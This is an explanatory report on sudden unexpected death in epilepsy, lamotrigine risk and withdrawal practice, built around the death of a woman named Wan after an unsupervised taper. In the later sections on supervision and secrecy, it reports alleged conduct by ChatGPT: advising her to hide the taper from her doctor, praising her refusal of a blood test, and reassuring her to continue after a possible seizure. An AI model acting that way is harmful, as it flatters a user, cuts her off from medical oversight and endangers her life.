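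If a focal seizure affects the brain's language areas, usually on the left side, a person may be awake and able to hear but unable to speak, read or understand speech. If it affects the areas involved in awareness and memory, the person may stop responding, or continue a simple activity and not remember it afterward.

These seizures can become status epilepticus. Watson (1991), in *Status Epilepticus*, lists a form in which loss of language is the main symptom. In Basel and Geneva, 22% of all cases were focal seizures that altered consciousness without prominent movements or coma, and another 7% were focal seizures without prominent movements in people who remained conscious. A relative might think such a person was only confused, tired or withdrawn.

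Poor sleep, anxiety, migraine, low mood and the medication itself can cause similar complaints. A clinician tries to tell these apart from seizures by asking whether the episodes start suddenly, whether they resemble each other and the person's earlier seizures, and whether they began or became more frequent after a dose cut. A witness can often describe more of an episode than the patient can. An EEG during an episode may show whether it is a seizure, but a short recording between episodes can be normal even in a person with epilepsy.

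Doctors have particular reason to consider seizures first when the symptoms appear during a taper, because if they mistake a seizure for a bad night, the dose continues to fall while the seizures become more frequent or start to spread. Mistaking a bad night for a seizure may lead to an unnecessary appointment or a delay in the taper.

A patient who cannot speak or understand words cannot phone for help, and one who loses awareness may not know that anything has happened. An account written afterwards, like Wan's messages to ChatGPT, can include only what the person remembers.

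## Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and its link to uncontrolled seizures

SUDEP kills about one in 800 adults with epilepsy each year, and between one in 200 and one in 400 of those with more severe epilepsy. In most of the deaths that hospital equipment has recorded, the person had a convulsive (tonic-clonic) seizure and then stopped breathing. If stopping lamotrigine raised Wan's risk, it probably did so by letting her focal seizures spread into convulsions or, if she already had convulsions, by making them more frequent.

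### How often it happens

Researchers usually give the rate of SUDEP per 1,000 person-years, which could mean 1,000 people followed for one year or 100 people followed for ten. In 2017 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Epilepsy Society published a guideline that put the rate at 1.2 in adults and 0.22 in children. *Update on the Genetic Basis of Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy* gives these figures and the similar result of a 2018 meta-analysis. *Current perspectives in sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP)* (Mann, Schubert-Bast and colleagues, 2026) adds newer estimates for people with more severe epilepsy.

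| People studied | SUDEP deaths per 1,000 person-years (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Children, 2017 guideline | 0.22 (0.16 to 0.31) |
| Adults, 2017 guideline | 1.20 (0.64 to 2.32) |
| 45 cohorts combined, 2018 | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.2) |
| French patients under assessment for surgery, 2026 | 2.64 (1.36 to 3.92) |
| Patients from American and British monitoring units, 2025 | 4.76 (3.37 to 6.53) |
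| People with Dravet syndrome, a severe genetic epilepsy, 2016 | 9.32 (4.46 to 19.45) |

Older estimates for drug-resistant epilepsy vary more. *Ranking the Leading Risk Factors for Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy* (DeGiorgio, Markovic and colleagues, 2017) gives a range of 2.46 to 5.94, while *Pathophysiological frameworks and emerging preventative strategies in SUDEP* (2026) cites 6.3 to 9.3. Some of the variation comes from how researchers choose patients and count deaths. A firm diagnosis requires an autopsy, and many doctors and medical examiners never record SUDEP as a possible cause. Mann and colleagues note that the rate seems to have declined in recent years, for unknown reasons.

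The French, American and British patients are the most similar to Wan, because her doctors had discussed surgery with her. At those patients' rates, the chance of dying of SUDEP in any 25-day period is about one in 5,500 to one in 3,100. Wan's own risk on the full dose may have been higher or lower, depending mainly on whether she had convulsions. Mann and colleagues report that the SUDEP rate peaks among people in their twenties and thirties.

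The starting risk of sudden death is so low that most people would survive a month without medication even if stopping it multiplied that risk several times. Accounts from people who stopped without harm are therefore poor evidence that stopping is safe.

### What recordings show about the last minutes

Most SUDEP deaths are unwitnessed, but a few have occurred in epilepsy monitoring units while cameras and electrodes were recording. Ryvlin, Nashef and colleagues (2013) set out to collect these cases in *Incidence and mechanisms of cardiorespiratory arrests in epilepsy monitoring units (MORTEMUS)*. They asked 160 units in Europe, Israel, Australia and New Zealand about every patient whose heart or breathing had stopped, and 147 replied. They also invited units elsewhere to send similar cases.

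They gathered 29 cases. Sixteen were SUDEP, nine were near-SUDEP, in which resuscitation revived the patient at least for a time, and four were deaths from other causes. Ten of the SUDEP recordings included both heartbeat and breathing, and all ten followed the same pattern:

1. The patient had a tonic-clonic seizure that had started in one part of the brain and spread.
2. After the convulsion, the patient breathed rapidly, at 18 to 50 breaths a minute.
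3. Within three minutes, breathing and heartbeat both began to fail. Some patients died at this point.
4. In the others, breathing and heartbeat partly recovered and then failed again. Breathing stopped for good within 11 minutes of the end of the seizure, and the heart stopped afterwards.

This order of events suggests that the heart usually stops because breathing has stopped. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson had already noticed in 1899 that patients stopped breathing and turned blue after convulsions, according to *Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy: Central Respiratory Chemoreception* (2025).

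Fourteen of the 16 SUDEP cases happened at night, when wards have fewer staff. The MORTEMUS team concluded that inadequate supervision had "probably" made deaths on these wards more likely and that drug withdrawal had "possibly" done so. The weaker word for withdrawal is reasonable because most patients in monitoring units have their medication reduced, which left few patients on a full dose for comparison.

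The overall death rate on the wards was 5.1 per 1,000 patient-years (2.6 to 9.2), close to the 4.76 that the later American and British study found among similar patients, whose follow-up was mostly at home. The rates could be similar because withdrawal adds little danger or because ward staff prevent many of the deaths it would otherwise cause. Staff can turn a patient over, give oxygen and start resuscitation, and some of the nine near-SUDEP patients would presumably have died if they had been at home.

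Deaths recorded since then mostly fit the pattern. *SUDEP update 2026* (Ryvlin and Rheims, 2026) describes a man who died at home while wearing a portable monitor. After a convulsion, his breathing stopped before his heart did, as in the hospital cases. He had had only three seizures in his life. Four other patients died without a seizure beforehand, though their breathing also failed first. Three of those four had electrodes inside the skull, which may have contributed. In three near-SUDEP cases, the heart went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood, after a convulsion, and an electric shock restored its normal rhythm. A minority of SUDEP cases may therefore begin in the heart.

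### Why breathing stops

Nerve circuits in the brainstem drive breathing. When sleepers breathe too little, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and neurons that produce the chemical serotonin respond by stimulating breathing and waking them. In the model Mann and colleagues describe, a convulsive seizure releases adenosine, a chemical that suppresses these neurons, so the person neither wakes nor breathes harder as carbon dioxide rises.

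Lying face down makes this worse, because the bedding can block the nose and mouth. Ryvlin and Rheims cite reports from relatives and others on 407 SUDEP deaths, in which 69% of the people died at night and 63% were lying face down.

The details of the model come largely from animals, and some experiments contradict it. If adenosine suppresses breathing, drugs that block adenosine should prevent deaths, but high doses of two such drugs, caffeine and theophylline, increased deaths among mice prone to fatal seizures. In another rodent experiment, electrically stimulating the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, reduced deaths. According to *SUDEP From Prediction to Prevention* (2026), the stimulation did not always restore breathing, perhaps because the animals' vocal cords had closed.

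Focal seizures can also interrupt breathing. Mann and colleagues report pauses in breathing in about 6% of seizures that stay focal, and doctors have recorded blood oxygen as low as 30% during a focal seizure with impaired awareness (normal is above 95%). However, deaths after a purely focal seizure seem uncommon.

### Tonic-clonic seizures and living alone

Recorded deaths are too few to show who is most at risk, so researchers use case-control studies, which compare people who died with similar people who did not. The largest recent one covered all of Sweden and compared 255 people who had died of SUDEP with 1,148 living people with epilepsy. Its results are odds ratios, which are nearly the same as risk ratios for an event this rare.

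People who had a tonic-clonic seizure in the previous year were 27 times as likely to die of SUDEP as those who did not (95% confidence interval 14.9 to 48.4). For people whose tonic-clonic seizures came at night, the ratio was 15 (9.6 to 24.5). People who had only other kinds of seizure had no clear increase in risk (ratio 1.15). Mann and colleagues give further results from the same study.

| Circumstance | Comparison | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
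|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 tonic-clonic seizures in the past year | None | 19.5 (11.9 to 31.9) |
| 4 to 10 | None | 28.2 (15.4 to 51.9) |
| More than 10 | None | 26.4 (14.6 to 47.6) |
| Living alone | Sharing a bedroom | 6.1 (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Sharing a home but not a bedroom | Sharing a bedroom | 2.4 (1.4 to 4.3) |

Most of the increase in risk comes between having no convulsions and having a few. Beyond about four a year, further convulsions made no measurable difference to the risk. If all of Wan's seizures on lamotrigine were focal, having four to ten a month would not by itself have put her at high risk, but even one or two convulsions during the taper could have moved her into a much higher-risk group. If she was already having convulsions every few months, her risk was high before she changed her dose, and the taper may have added less to it.

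The hospital patients in Chengdu make the first possibility plausible, since three of them had their first convulsion after doctors withdrew their medication.

The 2017 guideline had already named convulsions as the main risk factor. It linked three or more a year to a 15-fold increase in risk, according to Practical Neurology (2017). That estimate and the Swedish ones all come from reviewing the histories of people who had died. Doctors may ask more about a patient's seizures after a death than they would about a living patient's, which could make the estimates too high.

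Ochoa-Urrea, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Risk markers for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy*, avoided this problem by collecting the information first. Between 2011 and 2021 they enrolled 2,632 children and adults at eight American monitoring units and one British one, then followed them through clinic visits, records and telephone calls. They lost touch with 164. Among the remaining 2,468 there were 38 SUDEP deaths, though only 12 were definite cases.

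The hazard ratio, which compares how fast deaths occur in two groups, was 7.62 for people who lived alone (3.94 to 14.71) and 3.10 for people who had had three or more convulsions in the year before they joined the study (1.64 to 5.87). Longer pauses in breathing also predicted SUDEP. The rate of death was 32% higher for each extra ten seconds without breathing after a seizure (14% to 54%) and 11% higher for each extra ten seconds during a seizure (5% to 18%). The link with pauses during seizures was no longer significant when the researchers left out the least certain cases.

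A ratio of 3.10 for convulsions is far below the Swedish figures, partly because the comparison groups differed. The Swedish group had had no convulsions in the past year. The American and British group also included people who had had one or two, and almost everyone in that study had epilepsy serious enough to need monitoring. The researchers also counted convulsions only at the start, and some patients' seizures must have improved or worsened in the following years, which would weaken the measured link.

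A French study with a similar design followed 1,074 adults with drug-resistant focal epilepsy. It recorded 18 cases of SUDEP, too few for precise estimates. The ratio for having at least one convulsion a year was 5.64, but the confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 35.9. The ratio for having seizures mainly at night was 5.95 (1.23 to 28.74). The researchers had expected people whose blood oxygen fell below 80% around a seizure to be more likely to die later, but found no such difference.

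Some people with epilepsy who die suddenly have had no known recent convulsion. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trend of Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy Incidence Rate*, identified 44 probable cases among 10,128 patients in rural western China. Of those 44 people, 25 had no known tonic-clonic seizure in the three months before death. The researchers relied on interviews with families instead of autopsies, so some of these people may have died of something else, and a family can miss a convulsion at night. A fatal convulsion can also come after months without one, as it did for the man who had three seizures in his life.

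Living alone raises the risk in both the Swedish study and the American and British one, probably because nobody is there to turn the person over, rouse them or call for help in the few minutes when it might matter. In the Swedish study, sharing a home offered some protection and sharing a bedroom offered more, which supports this explanation. In people who had convulsions and did not share a bedroom, the odds of SUDEP were 67 times those of people with neither risk factor (29.7 to 151.9). The Swedish researchers estimate that 69% of the deaths among people who had convulsions and lived alone would not have happened if someone had been with them at night or if they had been free of convulsions.

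That estimate assumes that being alone causes the whole difference. People who live alone may also forget more doses, drink more or sleep less, and the study could not rule this out. Even so, the effect is large, it appears in two very different studies, and the recordings suggest a mechanism. Wan died alone in her apartment, so nobody was there to intervene.

Wan, who was 31 and had been diagnosed with epilepsy at 14, had two lesser risk factors for SUDEP regardless of what she did in 2026. In a pooled analysis of earlier case-control studies, the odds of SUDEP were 1.72 times as high when epilepsy had begun before the age of 16 (1.23 to 2.40) and 1.95 times as high when it had lasted more than 15 years (1.45 to 2.63).

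### Whether treatment prevents it

Trials of new drugs are the closest thing to a randomised test of whether treatment prevents SUDEP. In an add-on trial, people whose seizures continue despite treatment keep taking their usual drugs and also receive either the new drug or a placebo. The two groups start with equally severe epilepsy and differ in whether they receive the added drug.

In 2011 Ryvlin, Cucherat and Rheims combined the deaths from trials that compared new epilepsy drugs with placebo. According to *Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy: Addressing the Challenges* (2014), people who received an effective dose of the new drug died of SUDEP at less than one seventh of the rate of those on placebo.

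This is the best evidence that treatment itself prevents SUDEP, because participants were randomly assigned to receive the drug. In every other kind of study, people who receive more treatment differ from people who receive less, so the results can be confusing. For example, DeGiorgio and colleagues ranked taking no antiseizure medication third among the leading risk factors and taking three or more drugs fourth. Doctors prescribe three drugs for the people with the worst seizures, so a high death rate among those people does not mean that the drugs are harmful.

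The analysis rests on very few deaths because SUDEP is so rare. At a rate of 5 per 1,000 person-years, a three-month trial of 1,000 people would record about one death. A few more or fewer deaths in either group would change the ratio considerably, and the true benefit could be well below sevenfold. A sevenfold fall in deaths is also larger than the usual effect of new drugs on seizures would suggest, since they make only a minority of such patients seizure-free. The drugs may be better at preventing convulsions than at preventing seizures in general, or chance may have exaggerated the result.

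The trials also tested adding a drug, whereas Wan stopped one. People on placebo kept the protection they already had, so the analysis doesn't measure rebound after a drug is withdrawn. It also combined many drugs, so it can't provide a figure for lamotrigine alone. But people on placebo were still taking their usual medication, and no account of Wan's last weeks mentions a second antiseizure drug, so by the end she may have had less protection than they did.

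If stopping lamotrigine did raise her risk sevenfold, the chance of SUDEP over 25 days would rise from the earlier estimate of between one in 5,500 and one in 3,100 to between one in 790 and one in 440. This is an illustration, not an estimate of her risk, which would have changed daily as the drug level fell.

Ryvlin did not treat the pooled trials as proof. Two years later, Ryvlin, Nashef and Tomson (2013) wrote in *Prevention of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy* that no evidence-based prevention was available. Ryvlin and Rheims note that no randomised trial has yet been designed to test whether a treatment prevents SUDEP, though they think better seizure control probably does. Because of the pooled result, Mann and colleagues question whether it is ethical to leave people with drug-resistant epilepsy on placebo.

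Sveinsson, Andersson and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacologic treatment and SUDEP risk*, examined treatment in the same 255 Swedish cases. After adjusting for the number of convulsions each person had, they found that people on three or more antiseizure drugs had about a third of the risk of people on none (odds ratio 0.31, 0.14 to 0.67). Physician's Weekly quotes their advice to interpret this cautiously, because some earlier studies had found the opposite. Better adherence to medication was also associated with a lower risk, according to Healio's *Polytherapy, improved medication adherence reduce risk for SUDEP in Swedish cohort* (2020).

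Another Swedish result is a reason for doubt, because people who took statins, which lower cholesterol, also had a lower risk of SUDEP. Statins may protect in some unexplained way, but it is at least as likely that people who collect and take preventive drugs are in better general health or see their doctors more often. The same could be true of people who take their antiseizure medication faithfully.

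A later analysis of the Swedish data found that people who lived alone, did not take their medication as prescribed, had a history of convulsions at night and had had a convulsion in the past year were about 350 times as likely to die of SUDEP as people with none of these risk factors. Ryvlin and Rheims give the rate in this highest-risk group as 1.8 per 1,000 person-years. That figure looks like an error, because it is lower than the average for French surgical candidates and would mean a rate of only about one in 200,000 a year in the lowest-risk group. The 350-fold ratio may still be sound.

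Most people who die of SUDEP have not obviously stopped their medication. In a study that combined toxicology tests with prescription records, researchers found signs of poor adherence in 22% of cases. The figure was 24% in reports from families and others. *The Epilepsy Deaths Register*, which analyses the family reports, notes that most of the dead had no known problem with medication and did not live alone. SUDEP can therefore occur without missed medication, which is not its usual explanation. These percentages don't show how much missed medication raises the risk, since that would require knowing how common it is among similar people who survive.

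Evidence from surgery is consistent with the drug trials. Among 1,062 people who had epilepsy surgery in Britain, the SUDEP rate afterwards was 0.84 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 4 or more in people with drug-resistant epilepsy who do not have surgery. Seizure-related deaths were more common in those whose seizures continued. Surgeons select patients who are likely to do well, and this must explain some of the lower rate after surgery, but the findings are what one would expect if stopping seizures prevents SUDEP.

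### Whether lamotrigine itself could be to blame

Some neurologists have suspected that lamotrigine causes SUDEP in certain people. Aurlien and Taubøll (2024) make the case for this view in *Antiseizure medication and SUDEP*. If lamotrigine had this effect on Wan, stopping it might have lowered her risk.

A 2007 report described four women who had died of SUDEP, all of whom had genetic epilepsy and were taking lamotrigine alone. Aurlien and colleagues followed this up with a Norwegian study, published in 2012, which found that the rate of SUDEP was five times as high in women who took lamotrigine as in women who did not. Of the women who had died, 58% had been taking it, compared with 24% of living women of similar age. The study found no such difference in men. It was small and did not adjust for how many seizures the women had.

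A much larger analysis by Hesdorffer and colleagues in 2011 combined 289 SUDEP cases from four countries. In idiopathic generalised epilepsy, a group of largely genetic epilepsies in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start, people on lamotrigine had 2.2 times the odds of SUDEP (1.14 to 4.23). The analysis found no increase among people with focal epilepsy (odds ratio 1.04, 0.57 to 1.92).

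Hesdorffer and colleagues then reanalysed their data, adjusting for the number of tonic-clonic seizures. They concluded that these seizures, not the choice of drug, raised the risk. For women taking lamotrigine alone the ratio was 6.6, but the confidence interval, from 0.3 to 174.9, was so wide that the figure is almost meaningless.

Aurlien and Taubøll object that this adjustment hides one of the ways a drug can do harm. If lamotrigine controls convulsions less well than another drug in women with generalised epilepsy, more of the women taking it will have convulsions, and more will die. Comparing only women with equal numbers of convulsions removes this difference in deaths, even though some of the women would have survived on the other drug. The objection is sound for deciding which drug to prescribe. But researchers testing whether lamotrigine is directly toxic, for instance to the heart,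 need the adjustment to distinguish toxicity from poor seizure control.

Neither version of the argument implies that someone who benefits from lamotrigine is safer with no drug. Aurlien and Taubøll themselves write that SUDEP rates are highest in untreated people, and they accept the sevenfold benefit from the pooled trials.

The possible toxic effect is a disturbed heart rhythm. Heart muscle has sodium channels, and a drug that blocks them can slow the electrical signal that coordinates each beat. In laboratory experiments, lamotrigine also blocked a potassium current that helps heart cells reset between beats. In 2021 the FDA warned that the drug could cause dangerous heart rhythms in people with heart disease, including inherited faults in the heart's channels such as Brugada syndrome. It based the warning on laboratory studies, not on a count of deaths among patients.

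A task force of two epilepsy organisations replied that it had found no clinical studies in which lamotrigine was riskier for the heart than other antiseizure drugs. Aurlien and Taubøll point out that the studies it cited included only people without known heart disease, whereas the FDA was worried about people who have it. A systematic review in 2022 concluded that the evidence was insufficient either way. The same year, Danish researchers found in national registers that people with existing heart conditions were no more likely to die if they took lamotrigine. They did find modest increases in deaths that doctors had attributed to epilepsy or to unknown causes. These increases could be an effect of the drug, or could arise because people take lamotrigine for epilepsy.

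*Risk of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) with lamotrigine* (Nightscales, Barnard and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct recent test. The study used records from monitoring units in Melbourne and New York to match 101 people who later died of SUDEP with 199 who were still alive, by hospital, age, sex and year of admission. A third of those who died were taking lamotrigine when admitted, compared with 39% of the others. After adjustment for seizures and other differences, people on lamotrigine had a hazard ratio of 0.56 (confidence interval 0.31 to 1.01). The result narrowly fails to show that lamotrigine protects against SUDEP, but it makes a large increase in risk very unlikely. Recent tonic-clonic seizures roughly doubled the risk whether or not people took lamotrigine (hazard ratio 2.24, 1.07 to 4.68).

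The study's main weakness is that it relied on what people were taking at admission, but half of those who died did so more than four years later. Among the people who died, nearly three quarters of those on lamotrigine at admission whose later treatment was recorded were still taking it in their last year of life. The researchers lacked the same information for the survivors. They also did not analyse women with generalised epilepsy separately, so they could not test the group that Aurlien and Taubøll are most concerned about.

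Nightscales and colleagues also had post-mortem blood results for 14 people who had been prescribed lamotrigine in the year before they died. In eight of them, the level was below the therapeutic range. This proves little without a comparison group, but some of these people may have died because they were taking too little of the drug, so a prescription alone doesn't show that lamotrigine caused a death.

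Other studies that accounted for seizure frequency had findings consistent with those of Nightscales and colleagues. Sveinsson and colleagues found no increase in risk with lamotrigine, and *Drug-induced Sudden Death* reports that, in the Swedish data, combinations of three or more drugs that included lamotrigine were among those linked to a lower risk. An analysis of randomised trials of lamotrigine also found no increase. The remaining doubt is about women with generalised epilepsy and people with heart disease.

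Wan was a woman, but she does not otherwise appear to belong to either group. Descriptions of her seizures fit focal epilepsy, in which Hesdorffer and colleagues found no added risk from lamotrigine, and public accounts do not mention a heart condition. A direct toxic effect is also hard to reconcile with the timing of her death. She had taken 400 mg a day without reported heart trouble, and she died with little of the drug left in her blood, according to the medical examiner's measurement.

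## Medical guidance on stopping lamotrigine compared with the alleged taper

The alleged taper, from 400 mg to zero in about 25 days, was slower than the two-week minimum on lamotrigine's US label. But it was several times faster than most tapers in the trials, whose patients, unlike Wan, had stopped having seizures. The label's minimum applies once a doctor and patient have a reason to stop the drug, and does not mean that stopping is safe for everyone who takes it. The alleged taper differed most from medical practice in the choice of patient, the lack of supervision and the response to her symptoms.

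### What the two-week minimum is for

According to EconoTimes, the FDA's 2025 label for Lamictal calls for doctors to reduce the dose in stages over at least two weeks, generally by about half each week, because stopping abruptly may make seizures more frequent. Doctors may reduce it faster if safety requires it.

The two-week minimum has to cover many kinds of patient, including some who have had no benefit from lamotrigine and others who are already taking a replacement. The label allows exceptions because a patient with a severe rash, for example, may have to stop at once if continuing could be more dangerous than a seizure. For everyone else, tapering over two weeks avoids the sudden loss of protection caused by stopping a full dose at once.

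Little evidence supports the two-week minimum. In the randomised trials that compared taper speeds, the fastest taper took a month, and the patients were children who no longer had seizures. The minimum is better understood as a precaution against abrupt withdrawal than as a speed that researchers have shown to be safe.

### The speed of the alleged taper

News reports of the complaint give the starting dose, the final dose and the approximate length of the plan, but not each step. An even taper would lower the dose by an average of 16 mg a day, or 28% of the original dose each week. The table compares this average with the label and with the planned withdrawals described earlier.

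| Taper | Patients | Time to zero | Average cut per week, as a share of the original dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA label, fastest routine schedule | People stopping lamotrigine | 2 weeks | 50% |
| Alleged taper | Wan, who had several seizures a month | About 25 days | 28% |
| Faster schedule in the American Academy of Neurology's 2021 advisory | Seizure-free children | About 6 weeks | 13 to 18% |
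| Italian trial, fast group | Adults seizure-free for at least 2 years | 60 days | 12% |
| Norwegian trial | Adults seizure-free for more than 2 years | 12 weeks | 8% |
| British trial | Adults and children seizure-free for at least 2 years | About 6 months | 4% |

The parents' complaint states that no doctor prescribed the plan and that it conflicts with the drug's approved guidance, according to *"אל תספרי לרופא"* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. If that guidance is the two-week minimum, the plan's average speed does not support the claim of a conflict. OpenAI's lawyers could fairly point out that a doctor following the label might have taken another patient off the same dose in little more than half the time.

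The estimated blood levels also differ. The next table shows them for the 60 kg person from the earlier example, whose level averages 8 µg/mL on 400 mg a day. In the label column, a doctor halves the dose for the first week, halves it again for the second week and then stops the drug.

| Days since the first cut | Even 25-day taper (µg/mL) | Two-week taper (µg/mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
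| 14 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 21 | 1.8 | less than 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.5 | less than 0.1 |

The person on the slower taper has more lamotrigine in the blood at every point and takes more than twice as much over the 25 days (4,800 mg compared with 2,100 mg). If Wan had kept to an even schedule, she would have lost her protection more gradually than the label requires.

She may not have kept to a taper schedule. Her father remembers her saying on a call in early February that she had cut her usual dose by a quarter, which would have left her on 300 mg a day. By her own account, she was taking no lamotrigine by the evening of February 11 at the latest. Even if the call was on February 1, she went from 300 mg to zero in ten days, a reduction of 52% of the original dose per week, which is slightly faster than the label's usual rate. If the call was on February 5, the rate was about 88% per week.

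This calculation depends on one remembered remark, but it shows why the 25-day average is not enough to tell whether she stayed within the label's limit. The parents also allege that ChatGPT sped up the plan after it began. The dated schedules in the chat logs, and a count of her remaining tablets if anyone made one, would be much better evidence of how fast she actually tapered.

Her deadline seems to have determined the plan's length. According to the complaint as ynet reports it, her employment and work authorisation were due to end on February 11, the day before her planned first day without lamotrigine. A clinician would normally set the pace by how the patient responded to each dose cut. The deadline left little time for that, or for her to benefit from any improvement in her speech before she needed a new job.

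### Why eligibility matters more than speed

The American Academy of Neurology's advisory covers people who are already seizure-free, and its six-week schedule comes from a trial in children. A doctor could not use it to justify a six-week taper for an adult with active epilepsy, let alone a 25-day one.

For people in remission, the decision to stop depends on how likely the seizures are to return. Doctors consider how long the person has been well, the type of epilepsy and how a seizure would affect work, driving and safety. The patient may reasonably accept some risk in exchange for fewer side effects. Wan was not in remission, and she could expect to lose the improvement from lamotrigine if she stopped without a replacement.

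Poolos objected to any taper because of her history. He is her doctor, not an independent expert, and his comments also defend the treatment he had chosen, but his reasoning is consistent with the trials.

Other doctors' comments on the case are less detailed. According to an AI-generated summary published with The Straits Times' reprint of The New York Times article, doctors called the reduction unsafe and warned that it could trigger seizures. The summary does not name the doctors or specify whether they objected to the speed, to stopping at all or to the lack of supervision.

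A taper over two or six months would have been much closer to ordinary practice and would have given Wan more time to notice that she was getting worse, but it would still have left a person with active epilepsy taking no antiseizure medication. A doctor might have had good reason to take her off lamotrigine in two weeks if she had developed a dangerous reaction to it, with another drug to protect her in the meantime.

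### Supervision and the response to new symptoms

Doctors sometimes reduce these drugs much faster than in the alleged taper, but they prepare for seizures first. The table compares the alleged taper with hospital withdrawal and with the fast group in the Italian trial.

| | Hospital withdrawal | Italian trial, fast group | Alleged taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To record seizures or settle a diagnosis | To stop treatment after a long remission | To improve speech before job interviews |
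| Supervision | Staff watch the patient and the recordings | Doctors saw patients every 15 days for the first 60 days | No doctor supervised it, and ChatGPT advised her not to tell her primary care doctor |
| Response to a seizure | Staff give rescue drugs when needed and restore the usual medication before discharge | Patients restarted medication and saw a doctor within 72 hours | ChatGPT reassured her and advised her to continue |

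The alleged taper is hardest to defend on the last row. When warning signs appear during a taper, a doctor can stop reducing the dose or raise it again. ChatGPT advised Wan to keep to the plan even after the episode during the phone call with her father.

A clinician could have acted without first proving that this was a withdrawal seizure. The safer course was to pause the reduction and arrange an urgent assessment. A doctor might have raised the dose that day or prescribed a temporary second drug, depending on how much lamotrigine she was still taking and when she had last taken it. The doctor could also have told her father when to call an ambulance and asked whether someone could stay with her.

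The secrecy removed other chances to catch the problem. According to 新周刊, when Wan reported that she had declined the blood test on January 29, ChatGPT called this a "very prudent avoidance strategy" (translated). A doctor who does not know about a taper has no reason to ask about its effects and may misread a new symptom. For example, if Wan had mentioned only poor sleep and slow speech, the doctor might have suspected anxiety about her job.

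凤凰网 reports that the medical professionals the Times interviewed about Wan's antidepressant would not advise patients to change a dose in secret. Doing so is riskier with lamotrigine, because an unreported cut can lead to seizures within days.

### What a doctor could have offered for slowed speech

According to ynet, Wan struggled to find words in English, Mandarin and the Wu dialect she grew up speaking. The problem deserved treatment, and a doctor would usually have started by finding out how much of it came from lamotrigine.

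Her history suggests other causes were worth considering. She had also lost words on two earlier drugs, so she may have been unusually sensitive to antiseizure medication, or her epilepsy may have been impairing her speech throughout. Depression can also slow thinking and speech, and 新周刊, citing the complaint, reports that her doctor had recorded moderate to severe depressive symptoms. Tests of language and memory, and an EEG long enough to catch seizures she had not noticed, might have helped distinguish between these causes.

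Measuring her blood level of lamotrigine would have been most useful before she changed the dose. A high result would have made lamotrigine a more likely cause and a smaller dose more reasonable, but a low or average result would not have ruled out the drug, because some people have side effects at ordinary levels.

**Changing the timing of the doses** may ease side effects that are worst when the drug's level peaks. A doctor can split the dose or prescribe an extended-release tablet to reduce the peaks without lowering the daily total. In the worked example, the level would swing between about 11 and 6 µg/mL if the person took the whole 400 mg once a day, but between about 9 and 7 µg/mL if they split it into two doses. Whether such a change would have helped Wan depends on how she was taking the drug and whether her speech varied through the day.

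A doctor might have lowered the dose slightly and held it there while Wan and her family kept a record of her seizures and speech. She would have kept most of her protection against seizures, and the doctor could have returned her to the old dose without the months-long restart that a longer gap in treatment requires. Poolos ruled out taking her off lamotrigine, but it is unclear what he would have thought of a small reduction. Even that would have carried some risk, because her seizures were only partly controlled.

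The doctor would have needed time to judge the effect of a dose cut. If someone averages four seizures a month and they occur at random, about one month in 20 will have eight or more without any change in treatment. Seizures often come in clusters, which makes chance variation larger. A bad week after a small cut would therefore be a reason for caution, but it would not prove that the cut was responsible. A quiet week would be even weaker evidence that the cut was safe. A convulsion or an unusually long seizure would require immediate action.

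**Changing to another drug.** Doctors usually add the new drug and raise it to a dose that should work before they reduce the old one. The overlap protects the patient until it is clear whether the new drug suits them, though taking both can temporarily worsen side effects. This option was less attractive for Wan, who had told another doctor after a bad experience with a new drug in 2021 that she was reluctant to try a different one.

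Poolos had previously agreed to change her antidepressant in response to her concerns. This suggests that she could have raised the speech problem with him and been taken seriously, though it doesn't show what he would have agreed to for lamotrigine, where the risks were greater.

None of these options was certain to make her fluent by mid-February. A blood test or a change in timing could have been quick, while a careful dose reduction or a new drug might have taken months. A doctor could have supported a request for extra time in technical tests or interviews, but could not have extended her immigration deadline. ChatGPT forecast that her speech would improve in time, which her doctors could not honestly have promised.

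## What the post-mortem evidence can show about the cause of death

The medical examiner's finding of SUDEP means the examination detected no other cause of Wan's death, but what triggered it remains unknown. Her blood contained little lamotrigine, which fits the alleged taper, but several other patterns of taking the tablets could have produced the same result. If the taper more than doubled her risk of SUDEP, it probably contributed to her death. An increase of that size is plausible, but no study has measured it in people like her.

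### How a medical examiner reaches the finding

When someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and without explanation, a medical examiner looks for causes other than epilepsy, such as heart disease, bleeding in the brain, a clot in the lungs, injury or drowning, and tests the blood for alcohol, poisons and signs of an overdose. Wan's last message was about a pain in her head, so bleeding in the brain was an obvious possibility, and an autopsy would normally detect it.

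Sun and Wang (2023), in *The application of SUDEP in forensic diagnosis*, add some conditions to the basic definition. The person must have died within minutes, during ordinary activity or sleep, and not from a known complication of a seizure, such as suffocation. The grade then depends mainly on the autopsy. *The Role of Loss‐of‐Function KCNH2 Variants in Cardiac Arrhythmias* sets out the standard grades from 2012, of which these apply to people who have died:

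| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Definite | An autopsy and toxicology tests reveal no other cause |
| Definite SUDEP plus | The same, but the person also had another condition that might have contributed |
| Probable | The circumstances fit, but there was no autopsy |
| Possible | There is a competing explanation for the death |

"Definite" refers to how thoroughly the examiner has excluded other causes. News reports of the complaint do not give a grade for Wan's death. The examiner ordered toxicology tests, so if those tests and a full autopsy found no other cause, her death would count as definite SUDEP.

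Some fatal heart conditions leave no visible trace at autopsy. For example, faults in KCNH2, a gene for one of the heart's potassium channels, can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and researchers have also linked them to seizures. *Confirmation of Cause of Death Via Comprehensive Autopsy* notes that guidelines on sudden cardiac death call for examiners to store blood for genetic testing, while autopsies of people with epilepsy have often been less systematic. If King County kept a suitable sample from Wan, a genetic test could provide evidence for or against an inherited heart condition.

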